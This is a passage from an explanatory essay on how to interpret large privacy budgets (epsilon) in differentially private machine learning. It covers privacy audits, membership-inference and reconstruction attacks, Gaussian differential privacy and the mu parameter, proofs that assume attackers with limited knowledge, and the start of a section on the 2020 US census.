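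How much this matters depends on who can see the training. If a company trains a model in its own data centre and publishes only the final weights, outsiders see none of the intermediate steps. In federated learning, every participating phone receives a version of the model, and Andrew and colleagues note that someone who controls many phones could collect some or all of these versions. Such an attacker is much closer to the one assumed in the proof, so if the proven epsilon is 16, the actual epsilon against that attacker should be treated as 16 or close to it.

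Auditing individual steps is also a good way to find programming errors. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues deliberately broke a program with a stated epsilon of 1.27 per step. In one version, the program clipped the average gradient instead of each person's gradient, and they measured an epsilon above 35. In another, it drew its noise from only 100 possible random seeds. The new method detected this error, but two older methods did not. A similar mistake had appeared in the official example program for JAX, a popular machine-learning library.

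### A measured epsilon of zero

Modi and colleagues tried to lower the measured epsilon. During training, their program repeatedly removed the examples with the largest gradients in each class, five per class per pass in most of the image experiments. They proved that this leaves the formal guarantee unchanged. In the audit of digit-recognition models, the measured epsilon fell from 3.71 to 0 while the proven value stayed at 10. Accuracy dropped from 98.6% to 97.9%.

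The filter works because a canary that stands out enough to be detectable also has a large gradient, so the program discards it before the model memorises it. The researchers tried and failed to design an image that would escape the filter and still be detectable. They conclude that either the filtered training is more private than the proof shows, or existing audits miss some privacy leaks.

The researchers found one weakness themselves by letting the attacker choose gradients. The attacker inserts 500 canaries that push the model one way and 600 slightly smaller ones that push it the other way, so that without the filter the two groups cancel out. With the right settings, the filter removes only the first group, leaving nothing to cancel the second. The measured epsilon for the whole group of canaries rose from 4.43 to 27.26, so in this case the filter made the leak worse. The researchers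 couldn't reproduce the effect with real images because they couldn't control the size of the gradients well enough.

Any measured value near zero warrants caution because the same program, with the same settings and proven epsilon, can look perfectly private to one attacker and very leaky to another.

### The records that leak most

Many tests report an attack's average success, which can hide severe leaks. If a model completely exposes 1% of its training records and the attacker can only guess about the rest, the attacker's overall accuracy is 50.5%, barely better than a coin flip.

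Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses Are Misleading*, examined five defences that have no privacy proof. They found that earlier evaluations had underestimated leakage by about a factor of ten because they used weak attacks and didn't look at the most vulnerable records. One of the defences, HAMP, trains a model to be less confident and scrambles the confidence scores that users see. Aerni and colleagues ignored the scores and instead ran the model on 18 shifted or mirrored copies of an image, recording only whether it gave the expected label each time. Modi and colleagues repeated this attack with mislabelled images and identified 28.5% of training-set members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

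Supporters of large epsilons can also cite this study. Aerni and colleagues compared the five defences with DP-SGD, tuned for high accuracy and with so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless. All five did worse than DP-SGD. This weakens the case for switching to a method with no privacy proof when a small epsilon would reduce accuracy too much. It doesn't show that DP-SGD with a huge epsilon protects everyone, since the five defences it beat were weak.

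Some people are more exposed than others even when the epsilon is the same for everyone. Modi and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits so that three-quarters of each class had one colour and a quarter had the other. They measured an epsilon of 0.04 when the canary had the common colour and 1.15 when it had the rare one. Their filter reduces this kind of leakage partly by discarding unusual people's data. When only 0.5% of a class had the rare colour, the filter removed all of those images from training.

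Models with the same epsilon can also leak very different amounts of information, depending on training settings such as the learning rate. Hu and colleagues found this and called it "empirical privacy variance", according to *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), a study of whether results in the field can be reproduced. A company therefore can't audit one model and assume that the result holds for the next, even if epsilon stays the same.

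### Apple's mechanism, and systems that nobody has broken

In systems that add noise on the device, an attacker doesn't need to plant canaries, because each report comes from one person. In *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy* (2022), Gadotti and colleagues at Imperial College London simulated Apple's mechanism with Apple's own epsilon values and tested it against an attacker who holds many of a user's noisy reports. The attack groups the possible answers into pools, such as emojis of each skin tone, and uses Bayes' rule to work out which pool the user prefers. A second version inferred a person's political leaning from the news websites the person visited.

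A single report may reveal little, but the evidence compounds. If each report raises the odds of the right pool by a factor of 1.5, ten reports raise them by a factor of 58. With enough reports, the attack did much better than guessing, and it worked best on people with strongly one-sided habits. It also gave reliable confidence estimates, so an attacker could tell which users it had exposed. The formal bound would not have prevented this, because at Apple's published epsilon of 4 per emoji report, the total for ten reports is 40.

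The attack works only if somebody can link reports from the same phone, which Apple says it prevents by removing identifiers. If somebody intercepted the reports or Apple kept the identifiers, the result shows that the noise alone would not protect the users who are easiest to profile. The researchers did not attack Apple's servers, so the result doesn't show that anyone has learned an Apple user's preferences this way.

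There seems to be no public record of anyone recovering a person's data from a live system that uses differential privacy with a large epsilon. How reassuring this is depends on how many capable people have tried and whether they would have told anyone. If ten skilled teams attacked a system and all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same reasoning that limits an audit. For most systems, we don't know of even ten attempts. A model's owner can't detect membership inference on a downloaded copy, and a criminal who succeeded would have little reason to publish.

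The lack of known attacks is stronger evidence of privacy when anyone can obtain the output. Outsiders could identify people in the supposedly anonymous Netflix histories because the company had published them, and researchers can likewise spend years attacking published statistics or the weights of an open model. But outsiders need special access to study the reports that phones send to Apple or the intermediate models in Google's keyboard training. For those systems, the lack of a known attack is very weak evidence, and users depend on the proven epsilon and the company's own controls.

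## Reading a large epsilon as a limit on attack success

When an attacker can see every training step, audits find that the real epsilon is close to the proven one. Even against that attacker, a single published epsilon can make a system look much weaker than it is, because the proof usually establishes more than one number and reporting only one epsilon and one delta discards most of that information. Recovering it requires no new assumption about the attacker, who may still know everything except the target's record.

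An algorithm that satisfies the definition with one pair of epsilon and delta also satisfies it with infinitely many others, in which a smaller epsilon goes with a larger delta. Kulynych's *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning* gives the example of Gaussian noise with an epsilon of 2 at a delta of 10⁻⁵. Someone who knows only that pair has to allow for an attack that identifies 88% of members and wrongly flags 12% of non-members. Someone who knows all the pairs can rule out any attack that identifies more than 25% of members at the same false positive rate. The noise is the same in both cases, but the single pair also fits leakier algorithms, such as a coin-flip survey at epsilon 2, and a reader who has only that pair must assume the leakiest.

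### Why the epsilon of Gaussian noise depends on delta

For a single count, Laplace noise is the better choice. At an epsilon of 1, its standard deviation is 1.4, while Gaussian noise needs 3.7 at a delta of 10⁻⁵. Gaussian noise is better when one person can affect many numbers. Ted's *The magic of Gaussian noise* gives the example of a table that counts how many patients visited each of 50 kinds of medical specialist, where one patient may appear in all 50 counts. Laplace noise then needs a standard deviation of about 71 on every count, and Gaussian noise only about 26. Each training example can likewise affect every parameter of a model, so DP-SGD uses Gaussian noise.

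Gaussian noise has no finite epsilon at a delta of zero. For outputs far out in the tails, the ratio between the probabilities with and without one person's data grows without limit, although such outputs almost never occur. Any epsilon published for Gaussian noise therefore depends on the delta chosen with it.

### Telling two bell curves apart

*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) proposed stating the guarantee as a trade-off curve. For every false positive rate, the curve gives the lowest share of members that any attack could miss. The paper also defined a family of such curves with a single parameter, μ (mu). An algorithm satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with parameter μ if attacking it is at least as hard as the following game.

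Somebody draws one number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If Alice's record is absent, the curve is centred on 0, and if it is present, the curve is centred on μ. The attacker sees the number and guesses which curve it came from. The best strategy is to pick a threshold and guess "present" whenever the number is above it. A threshold of 1.28 gives false alarms 10% of the time, because 10% of the first curve lies above 1.28. The true positive rate is the share of the second curve above the same threshold. In general,

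true positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false positive rate) + μ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

For one release with Gaussian noise, μ is the most that one person can change the result, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. One person changes a count by at most 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 2 gives a μ of 0.5. *A Unified Interpretation of the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Kaissis, Knolle and colleagues, 2022) shows how (ε, δ) pairs relate to the curve of the highest true positive rate at each false positive rate. Each pair is a straight line with a slope of e^ε that starts at a height of δ and touches the curve at one point. Publishing one pair gives readers only that line and its mirror image, not the whole curve.

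### A training run with an epsilon of 8

*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) applies this to an image classifier that De and colleagues trained on the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10. Training with DP-SGD took 2,000 steps, with batches of about 16,000 photographs, and the model reached 81.4% accuracy at an epsilon of 8 and a delta of 10⁻⁵. Gomez and colleagues calculated a μ of 1.57 from the noise level, batch size and number of steps.

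At a false positive rate of 10%, an attacker can therefore identify at most 61% of members. The published pair alone gives a much weaker limit, which is 99.95% according to Gomez and colleagues and 99.97% by the formula. The table extends the calculation to lower false positive rates.

| False positive rate | Highest true positive rate, published pair alone | Highest true positive rate, μ = 1.57 | Epsilon and delta of the line that gives this limit | Epsilon with the same limit at delta zero |
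|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.97% | 61% | 0.78 and 0.395 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 99.97% | 22% | 2.4 and 0.11 | 3.1 |
| 0.1% | 99.97% | 6.4% | 3.6 and 0.027 | 4.2 |
| 0.01% | 30% | 1.6% | 4.6 and 0.006 | 5.1 |
| 0.001% | 3.0% | 0.35% | 5.5 and 0.001 | 5.9 |

The limit of 61% comes from a pair of epsilon and delta values that nobody would publish, because its delta of 0.395 would, on its own, allow an algorithm that printed 39.5% of the records in full. The published pair rules out that algorithm but allows a near-perfect attack, which the pair with the large delta rules out.

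The last column converts each limit back into the epsilon of a guarantee with no delta, using a measure that Terada and colleagues proposed and applied to the 2020 census. This equivalent epsilon rises as the attacker becomes more selective, so no single small number can replace the 8. It exceeds 8 only at false positive rates so low that the attack identifies about two members in 100,000.

The middle rows are the most worrying. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker who thought there was a 10% chance that Alice was in the data could be 88% sure after the test flagged her. If Alice is as exposed as the guarantee allows, the test flags her in about one of every 16 training runs. If all 50,000 photographs were that exposed, the attacker could correctly flag about 3,200 of them and wrongly flag only 50 out of 50,000 others. This is far better protection than the published pair suggests,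 but somebody who needs to keep their presence in a medical dataset secret might still find it unacceptable.

The same limits apply to other attacks. Gomez and colleagues explain that the false positive rate can be read as an attacker's chance of success without seeing the model, and the true positive rate as the highest chance after seeing it. An attacker who could guess Alice's diagnosis correctly 10% of the time could succeed up to 61% of the time after seeing the model. For a four-digit PIN, the chance could rise from 0.01% to as much as 1.6%.

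These limits are for the strongest attacker, and limits for attackers who know less need separate proofs. Each limit also covers only one photograph. Dong and colleagues show that μ doubles for two records, so someone with two photographs in the data has a μ of 3.14. The attacker could then detect the pair 97% of the time at a false positive rate of 10%.

### How good is a μ of 1.57?

Dong and colleagues call a μ of 0.5 reasonably private, 1 borderline and 3 "basically non-private". At 3, an attacker can keep the false positive and false negative rates both down to 7%. On this scale the classifier is somewhat worse than borderline. Gaussian noise with a μ of 1 has an epsilon of about 4.4 at a delta of 10⁻⁵, so the scale offers little reassurance about systems with an epsilon of 8 or 10.

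*On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) is stricter. To limit attacks as well as a given epsilon does at a delta of zero, it recommends setting μ to ε/5 as a cautious general rule, or ε/3 where rare events don't matter. Under the cautious rule, an epsilon of 1, the usual boundary for strong protection, becomes a μ of 0.2, and the classifier's μ is nearly eight times that.

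A team can also choose its noise by deciding how successful an attack may be, without choosing an epsilon first. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024) found in *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* that this can cut the noise by up to half for the same stated limit on attacks. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of sentences, accuracy rose by as much as 18 percentage points. Accuracy improves because the team adds less noise than it would if it calculated the limit from a single pair of epsilon and delta. Users still get the protection the team promised, but lose the extra protection that the additional noise gave them.

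The choice of limit matters. Kulynych and colleagues warn against setting noise by the attacker's average accuracy or advantage (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate). The classifier and a coin-flip survey with an epsilon of 1.3 both allow a maximum advantage of 0.57, so a team that looked only at advantage would consider them equally private. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can identify up to 6.4% of members with the classifier, compared with 0.4% with the survey.

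### When 8 is more private than 6

Gaussian noise with an epsilon of 6 at a delta of 10⁻⁵ has a μ of 1.31, while an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 10⁻⁹ gives a μ of 1.26. The second system's lower μ means that it adds more noise and is more private against every possible attack, despite its larger epsilon. Its epsilon is larger only because its builders chose a delta 10,000 times smaller. At a delta of 10⁻⁵, they could have reported an epsilon of about 5.7.

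Deltas in deployed systems range from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰. Terada and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how small a delta must be to count as negligible, so an organisation can lower its reported epsilon by choosing a larger delta.

Systems with the same epsilon and delta can also differ in how safe they are. In *Beyond the Calibration Point*, Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues (2024) describe an engineer who increases the batch size to use all of a computer's memory, then adds noise until the reported pair is the same as before. That pair is still a valid limit, but the rest of the guarantee has changed, and the model may have become easier to attack. The paper cites experiments in which such a change weakened protection against attackers who try to reconstruct training data.

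### Measuring what a summary loses

μ is a possible compromise between a single pair, which may lose too much information, and a whole curve, which may be awkward to publish. Gomez and colleagues test how well μ works using a measure called regret, which Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues introduced to compare algorithms.

Suppose an attacker starts with some belief about whether Alice is in the data and makes the best possible guess after seeing the output. The exact trade-off curve gives the lowest possible chance that this guess is wrong. A looser summary of the guarantee gives a lower chance of error, because it allows for a more accurate attacker. Regret is the largest gap between these two error rates over all starting beliefs.

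An attacker on the classifier who starts at even odds must be wrong at least 22% of the time, but the published pair alone guarantees an error rate of only 0.03%. The regret of reporting the pair is therefore 21.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for μ. Reporting ρ, the parameter Google used for its keyboard models, does no better than the pair on this run, with a regret of 21.8 points.

Gomez and colleagues treat μ as a complete description when regret is below one percentage point. Their rule of thumb is that DP-SGD meets this standard if the noise is at least twice the clipping length and training lasts at least 400 steps. But one percentage point is ten times a false positive rate of 0.1%, so low regret doesn't prove that μ is accurate for the most selective attackers. Any error is on the safe side, because Gomez and colleagues choose μ so that its curve never shows more protection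 than the exact one.

### Coin flips, Laplace noise and accounting errors

None of this helps a coin-flip survey, whose epsilon is already exact. For a survey with an epsilon of 8, the conversion formula gives a μ of 6.8, and Dong and colleagues say that a μ of 6 or more gives almost no privacy guarantee. The classifier has the same epsilon, but anyone could attack the survey successfully just by believing the answers.

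For small epsilons, μ can make a survey look less private than it is. The two-coin survey, with an epsilon of ln 3, converts to a μ of 1.35. A μ of 1.35 would allow an attacker to identify 16% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, but the survey's true limit is 3%.

The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between Laplace and Gaussian noise. Terada and colleagues compared the two at equal variance on a single count. Laplace noise looks much more private by epsilon, at 1 against 4.5 (with a delta of 10⁻¹⁰ for the Gaussian noise), but less private by μ, at 1.03 against 0.71. Which one protects better depends on the false positive rate the attacker accepts. At a false positive rate of 1%, Laplace noise allows a true positive rate of 2.7% and Gaussian noise 5.3%, but at 50%, Laplace allows 82% and Gaussian 76%. Anyone comparing different kinds of noise needs the curves, or at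 least the limits at several false positive rates.

Some algorithms have no useful μ. If researchers have proved only one (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero, they can't rule out that the algorithm sometimes publishes a record outright, and no finite μ holds for an algorithm that does. Nobody has yet worked out the general trade-off curve for some other methods, including one that picks the most popular answer from a set of noisy votes.

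Where μ does fit, its accuracy depends on the privacy accounting used to calculate it. Early work used a formula that is exact only for an infinite number of steps, and researchers later showed that it could understate the privacy loss of a real training run. Gomez and colleagues avoid this by calculating the curve numerically. However, one of their tables lists the classifier with 81.4% accuracy at a μ of 1.3, which would cut the limit at a false positive rate of 0.1% from 6.4% to 3.7%. A rough recalculation from the run's settings supports 1.57, the value that gives 6.4%. Their conversion table gives 1.67 for Gaussian noise with exactly the published epsilon and delta. This is higher than 1.57 probably because the original accounting was slightly loose. At 1.67 the attacker could catch 65% of members at a false positive rate of 10%, so nearly all the improvement over the limit from the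 published epsilon and delta comes from using the whole curve.

The calculation for DP-SGD also assumes that every example has the same independent chance of entering each batch. Google's 2020 Spanish keyboard model didn't meet a similar condition, and Google declined to claim an epsilon for it. A μ calculated this way would have been equally unproven.

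## Proofs for attackers with limited knowledge

The limits in the previous section hold against an attacker who knows every record except the target's and only has to tell two possibilities apart. Real attackers usually know less, and they often want to reconstruct something larger, such as a whole photograph or message. Several groups of theorists have proved that large epsilons protect people against such attackers. Each proof assumes there is something the attacker doesn't know or can't see, and the protection lasts only as long as that remains true.

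### One emoji out of 3,790

The simplest case is a randomised report with many possible answers. In Cyffers's example, a phone holds one true emoji out of K = 3,790. It sends the true one with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1), and otherwise one of the other 3,789 at random. For the report to be true 75% of the time, as in the two-coin survey, e^ε must be 3 × 3,789 = 11,367, so epsilon is about 9.3. At the survey's own epsilon of ln 3, the report would be wrong 99.92% of the time and nearly useless.

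The comparison with the survey makes emoji reports look a little more private than they are. A "yes" in the survey raises a 50% suspicion to 75%, whereas an emoji report can raise a suspicion of 1 in 3,790 to 75%. A report of a particular emoji multiplies the odds that it is the true one by 11,367, so the attacker's final suspicion depends on what they believed beforehand.

| Belief in an emoji before the report | Belief after the report names it |
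|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1.1% |
| 1 in 3,790 | 75% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.1% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.99% |

The last row describes an attacker who has already narrowed Alice's emoji down to two, perhaps the flags of two rival countries. Three quarters of the time, the report is one of those two flags, and the attacker can be almost certain that it is Alice's. The rest of the time, the report is some third emoji, and the attacker learns nothing and has to guess between the two. Overall, they pick the right flag 87.5% of the time, compared with 99.99% for a yes-or-no survey at the same epsilon. Having many possible answers reduces the leak, but an attacker who starts with enough knowledge can still usually identify Alice's emoji.

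### Guessing a whole record

In *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning* (2018), Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apple, used the same idea to defend large local epsilons. They considered federated learning, where unprotected updates from phones are dangerous because, in simple models, an update is the user's data multiplied by a number. But the noise added at a small local epsilon ruins training. In one simulation with 500-dimensional data, the model did no better than guessing until epsilon reached about 63.

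Bhowmick and colleagues considered two attackers. One is a "curious onlooker", such as an employee, who can see each phone's updates but knows little about its owner. The other is a powerful outsider who sees the finished model and may know a great deal. They wrote that a small epsilon is essentially the only effective protection against the outsider. Their system therefore adds noise on the phone, with epsilons from 50 to 10,000, and again on the server, with a central epsilon between about 1.8 and 3 for a population of ten million. *sqSGD* (2022), a later method for training on phones, uses their argument to justify large local epsilons, as long as the attacker's prior beliefs aren't too concentrated.

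The argument rests on a theorem that limits how much an algorithm's output can help an attacker guess. Suppose the attacker's best guess before seeing the output would be close enough to the truth with probability p. If the algorithm has a delta of zero, the attacker succeeds after seeing the output with probability at most e^ε × p. For a random 128-bit key, p is about e^−89, so even at an epsilon of 50 the chance stays below 1 in 10¹⁶. For a four-digit PIN, p is 1 in 10,000, so the bound reaches 1 at an epsilon of about 9.2 and no longer guarantees any protection.

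Photographs and other data with many dimensions, like the key, can be hard to guess. If an attacker thinks every direction in a 1,000-dimensional space is equally likely, the chance that a blind guess falls within 60 degrees of the right one is at most about e^−144. An epsilon of 100 can multiply that chance by at most e^100, which still leaves it at or below about e^−44. But prior knowledge adds directly to epsilon in the formula. If an attacker has reason to think some possibilities are e^20 times more likely than others, the guarantee weakens as much as if epsilon had risen by 20.

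The argument does not protect individual sentences at the epsilon of 10,000 that Bhowmick and colleagues used for a next-word model trained on Reddit comments. Each update drew on 1,000 sentences. Even if every word were picked at random from the model's vocabulary of 25,003, the chance p of guessing a 20-word sentence would be about e^−203, and real sentences are far easier to guess than random words. The theorem may rule out recovering all 1,000 sentences together, but it sets no limit on recovering any one of them. The researchers' own advice for text is more cautious. They say a phone should contribute only once it holds many varied messages, and epsilon should be at most a small fraction of the number of items it contributes.

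In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022), Balle, Cherubin and Hayes extended the theory to attackers who know every record except the target's. They also built an attack by training thousands of models, each with a different extra image in its training data, and then teaching a second network to work out the extra image from a model's parameters. When models were trained on handwritten digits without noise, the reconstructions had an average error of 0.0089, compared with 0.0232 for the most similar image the attacker already had. Adding noise during training defeated the attack even at large epsilons and barely reduced the model's accuracy. However, the attack also failed when the attacker didn't know the model's random starting parameters, so a more robust attack might have worked better against the noise too.

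Their theorem also covers Gaussian noise. If an algorithm has a given ρ and a blind guess succeeds with probability p, then

chance of reconstruction ≤ exp(−(√ln(1/p) − √ρ)²),

as long as ρ is less than ln(1/p). Take the Gboard model with a ρ of 1.86 and suppose that one phone's typing contains a four-digit PIN. The published epsilon of 10.61 sets no limit on guessing it, but the formula gives a limit of 6%. For a random nine-digit number the limit is about 1 in 26,000.

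Balle and colleagues also proved that, conversely, an algorithm must satisfy ordinary differential privacy if it reliably protects every record, even from attackers who have narrowed a record down to two candidates. No algorithm can therefore stop such attackers while its true epsilon stays large.

This theory explains part of what the canary experiments found. The Penn Treebank canary was one of a billion possible numbers, so the chance of extracting it is at most roughly e^ε divided by a billion. This limit is about 1 in 5 million at an epsilon of 5.26 and still under 1% at 16. Above 20.7 the formula gives a value greater than 1, which is no limit at all, so the theorem can't explain why the canary stayed hidden at epsilons of 89 and a billion. The theorem also protects a phone number that appears once in data with an epsilon of 5, but not one that appears 50 times, because the epsilon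 for all 50 appearances together is 250.

Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, derived a limit on reconstruction specifically for DP-SGD and found an attack that matches it in practice, so better mathematics could lower the limit only slightly. Training settings with the same epsilon and delta can also differ greatly in how well they prevent reconstruction, so a team that wants to rely on such a limit has to calculate it for its own training run.

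### How blurred a reconstruction has to be

Near-exact recovery is the right concern for a PIN, but even a blurred reconstruction of a photograph can do harm. In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, Bourne and Allison (2026) proved a lower bound on the average error of any reconstruction from DP-SGD. They assume an attacker who sees every training step and knows all the other records and what images in the population look like.

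In their proof, Bourne and Allison first add up the most information, in bits, that each step can reveal about one record. This maximum depends only on the noise and the sampling rate. They then estimate from a sample how varied the images are. Finally, they use a branch of information theory that gives the smallest possible error in describing a varied source with a limited number of bits.

On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, no attack at an epsilon of 16 can bring the average error below 51% of the error from always guessing the average face. The model reached 96.1% accuracy, one percentage point below the unprotected version. At an epsilon of 8, the minimum error was between 68% and 75% of the error from guessing the average image on all four image collections tested.

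This is a real guarantee at an epsilon that would usually be considered too large to protect anyone, and it doesn't require an ignorant attacker. But an attack with an error of 51% could still account for 74% of the variation in the pixels. The guarantee is also an average over the population, and Bourne and Allison note that particular people's records could be reconstructed more accurately. They assume that records are independent, so the theorem doesn't cover someone with several similar photographs in the data.

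### One limit for three kinds of attack

*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single rule covers all three risks. The attacker knows all the other records but has only probabilities for the target's. The limit on the attacker's success comes from the trade-off curve, as it did for the diagnosis and the PIN in the previous section. The false positive rate is set to the baseline, which is the attacker's chance of success without the output.

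Suppose a blind guess would single Alice out once in 5,000 tries. With Gaussian noise and a delta of 10⁻⁵, an attacker's chance of singling her out is at most about 6% at an epsilon of 10 and 46% at 20. Beyond about 35, the limit guarantees almost nothing. *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, SYNTHIA's interview with two of the researchers, blames poor conversion for the usual 99% risk figure at epsilons of 5 to 10. That is correct for Gaussian noise, but not for a coin-flip survey.

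The researchers' main example is the state-level part of the 2020 US census data, which has an epsilon of 10.6 at a delta of 10⁻¹⁰. Under a standard analysis, the release could raise an attacker's chance of success by more than 99 percentage points in the worst case. The method of Balle and colleagues lowers this upper bound to 73 points, and the new rule lowers it to 52.

For an attacker trying to learn whether someone has a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, Kulynych and colleagues put the increase in accuracy at under 0.001 percentage points. Their own rule seems to give about 0.01. Both figures are small mainly because an attacker who always guesses "healthy" is already right 99.99% of the time, which leaves hardly any room to improve.

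A more informative calculation treats the noise as Gaussian, so that an increase of 52 points corresponds to a μ of about 1.4. An attacker who wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 healthy people could then flag about 1% of those who have the disease. A flagged person's chance of having it would rise a hundredfold, from 0.01% to about 1%, so about 99% of the people flagged would not have it.

### Not knowing who else took part

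Suppose a hospital publishes the exact number of its 10,000 patients who smoke. An attacker who knows how many patients other than Alice smoke can subtract that number and learn whether she does. If the attacker instead thinks each patient is equally likely to smoke or not, the other patients' answers act as noise with a standard deviation of 50, which hides Alice's answer even though the hospital added no noise.

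*Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds this uncertainty into a definition called practical membership privacy. The attacker has a list of 2n people, knows that the dataset is a random half of it, and wants to find out whether Alice is in that half. The definition uses the same inequality as differential privacy, except that the probabilities are also averaged over the possible halves. If the inequality holds with v in place of epsilon, the attacker is right at most 1/(1 + e^−v) of the time.

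For some populations, v can be 75 times smaller than epsilon. If epsilon is 7.5, v is then 0.1, and the limit on the attacker's accuracy falls from 99.9% to 52.5%, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing.

The ratio of 75 is a favourable case. Lowy and colleagues simulated an algorithm that picks a centre for six data points drawn from a list of twelve. They used so few because the computing time grows exponentially with the number of points. The ratio was highest when the points were very similar, or when the list contained a few extreme outliers, since only an all-knowing attacker can exploit knowing which outliers are in the data. With ordinary bell-curve data, an epsilon of about 28.5 acted like one of 2.14, which still allows the attacker to be right 89% of the time.

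They also simulated adding Gaussian noise to the average of 100 records. An epsilon of 10 or more acted like an epsilon below 0.9, or about 71% accuracy for the attacker. But they used a delta of 0.01, which is equal to 1/n and far above the usual rule of thumb.

This does not establish why attacks on trained models do so badly, because the analysis covers two basic algorithms and not the thousands of steps in DP-SGD. Lowy and colleagues expect the ratio to improve with larger datasets, but their largest had 100 records. The theory also gives no general help to systems that add noise on the device. Each report then contains only one person's data, so the attacker has nobody else to be uncertain about, and Lowy and colleagues prove that the new definition is the same as ordinary differential privacy in this case.

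The protection in the hospital example fails if the hospital publishes a new exact total the day after Alice leaves, because anybody can subtract one total from the other. Lowy and colleagues acknowledge that later releases can reduce an attacker's uncertainty, so their guarantee doesn't add up across releases as epsilon does. They also construct an algorithm that meets their definition with a value of ln 2 but has no finite epsilon. They offer the definition as a way to understand differential privacy and don't recommend it as a replacement.

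### Hidden training steps

A company that publishes only its finished model hides the intermediate training steps, and simple arithmetic suggests when this should help. Suppose training takes 2,000 steps, each adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and Alice's data move the model by 1 in a single step. An attacker who sees that step has to detect a shift of 1 in noise of standard deviation σ, but one who sees only the finished model has to detect it in the combined noise of all 2,000 steps, whose standard deviation is about 45σ.

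Now suppose that Alice's data is used in every step and always pushes the model in the same direction. The pushes add up to 2,000, and the total noise is still only 45σ. An attacker who saw every step could do no better than one who didn't, so hiding the steps gives her no extra protection.

This fits Andrew and colleagues' audit, in which the estimates rose with the number of times a user took part.

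The arithmetic isn't a proof for neural networks, because one person's effect on an early step changes how everybody else's data move the model later. Mathematicians have proofs for simpler models, such as logistic regression, where a small enough training step never moves two versions of the model further apart. No proof can guarantee much stronger protection for all neural networks when only the finished model is visible, because the audits came close to the proven epsilon under that condition. Bourne and Allison assume that every step is visible, which they consider too cautious when a company releases only the final model. They leave the improvement to future work and expect that it may apply only to a particular network design.

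### Shuffled reports

Shuffling limits what an attacker sees of reports from phones, as hiding the steps does for training. An intermediary removes the names from a large batch of reports and mixes them, so the analyst can't tell who sent which report. Cyffers suggests shuffling as one remedy when careful accounting still gives a high epsilon.

With a million phones in the emoji example, about 250,000 reports are false. Each emoji receives about 66 of them, and that number typically varies by about 8, which is enough to hide Alice's single report, as in Gboard's noisy totals. The attacker who had narrowed her emoji down to two flags could pick the right one 87.5% of the time if they saw her own report, but only about 53% of the time from the shuffled reports, even if they knew every other user's true emoji.

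The protection comes from noise the designers chose, so it doesn't depend on the attacker being ignorant, but it does require enough false reports to conceal a real one. At an epsilon of 16, a million phones would add only about 0.1 false reports to each emoji's total on average. An attacker who knew the other users' emojis could then usually work out Alice's from the totals. Shuffling also fails if the intermediary keeps the names, or if the attacker controls most of the phones and can subtract their reports.

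### Which assumptions a deployer can check

An organisation can check the conditions it controls. It can keep the intermediate versions of a model private, unless it uses federated training, and it can count how often each person's data are used. It can also hire an independent company to shuffle reports, although the people who send them cannot confirm that the company does so.

What attackers know is much harder to check. Balle and colleagues consider it a strength of their theorem that it reduces this question to one number, the chance that a blind guess succeeds. But the limit it gives is very sensitive to that number. In the Gboard example, if an attacker knew the first two digits of the PIN, a blind guess would have a 1 in 100 chance of success instead of 1 in 10,000, and the limit would rise from 6% to 54%.

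Kulynych and colleagues suggest choosing the baseline by imagining particular attackers. For HIV status in a medical dataset, a "marketer" might know only how common HIV is, while a "journalist" might also know the patient's demographics. The researchers leave the detailed procedures to future work, and warn that an organisation could choose an unrealistically low baseline to make its system look safe. Bourne and Allison come closest to a checkable assumption, because they estimate the variety of the images from real data with 95% confidence. But nobody can tell from a sample what an attacker knows about one person.

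An organisation also can't know what attackers will learn after the release, which is a good reason to copy all of Bhowmick and colleagues' design and not just its large local epsilons. They assumed limited knowledge only for onlookers who could see individual updates. The central epsilon of 3 or less would still apply if an outsider with the finished model knew far more than they expected.

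## The 2020 US census and its epsilon of 19.61

The US Census Bureau attacked its own published tables before it chose a privacy budget for the 2020 census. It has since published the budget, the program that added the noise and the results of the attacks, so anyone can compare the proven limit on an attack's success with how well real attacks worked. The Bureau can't ignore the risk, because federal law makes it a crime to publish data that could be used to identify a particular person's answers.

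### Rebuilding the 2010 census from its tables

In 2010, the Bureau relied mainly on swapping, exchanging some households' records between locations before producing any counts. It then published more than 150 billion statistics, many for single census blocks, which are often just a few city streets and sometimes have only one resident. The Bureau assumed that totals were safer than individual records. It released individual records only as a 10% sample that identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people, but it set no such limits on the tables.

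In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption. They tried to work out every resident's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not) from 34 of the 180 published sets of tables.

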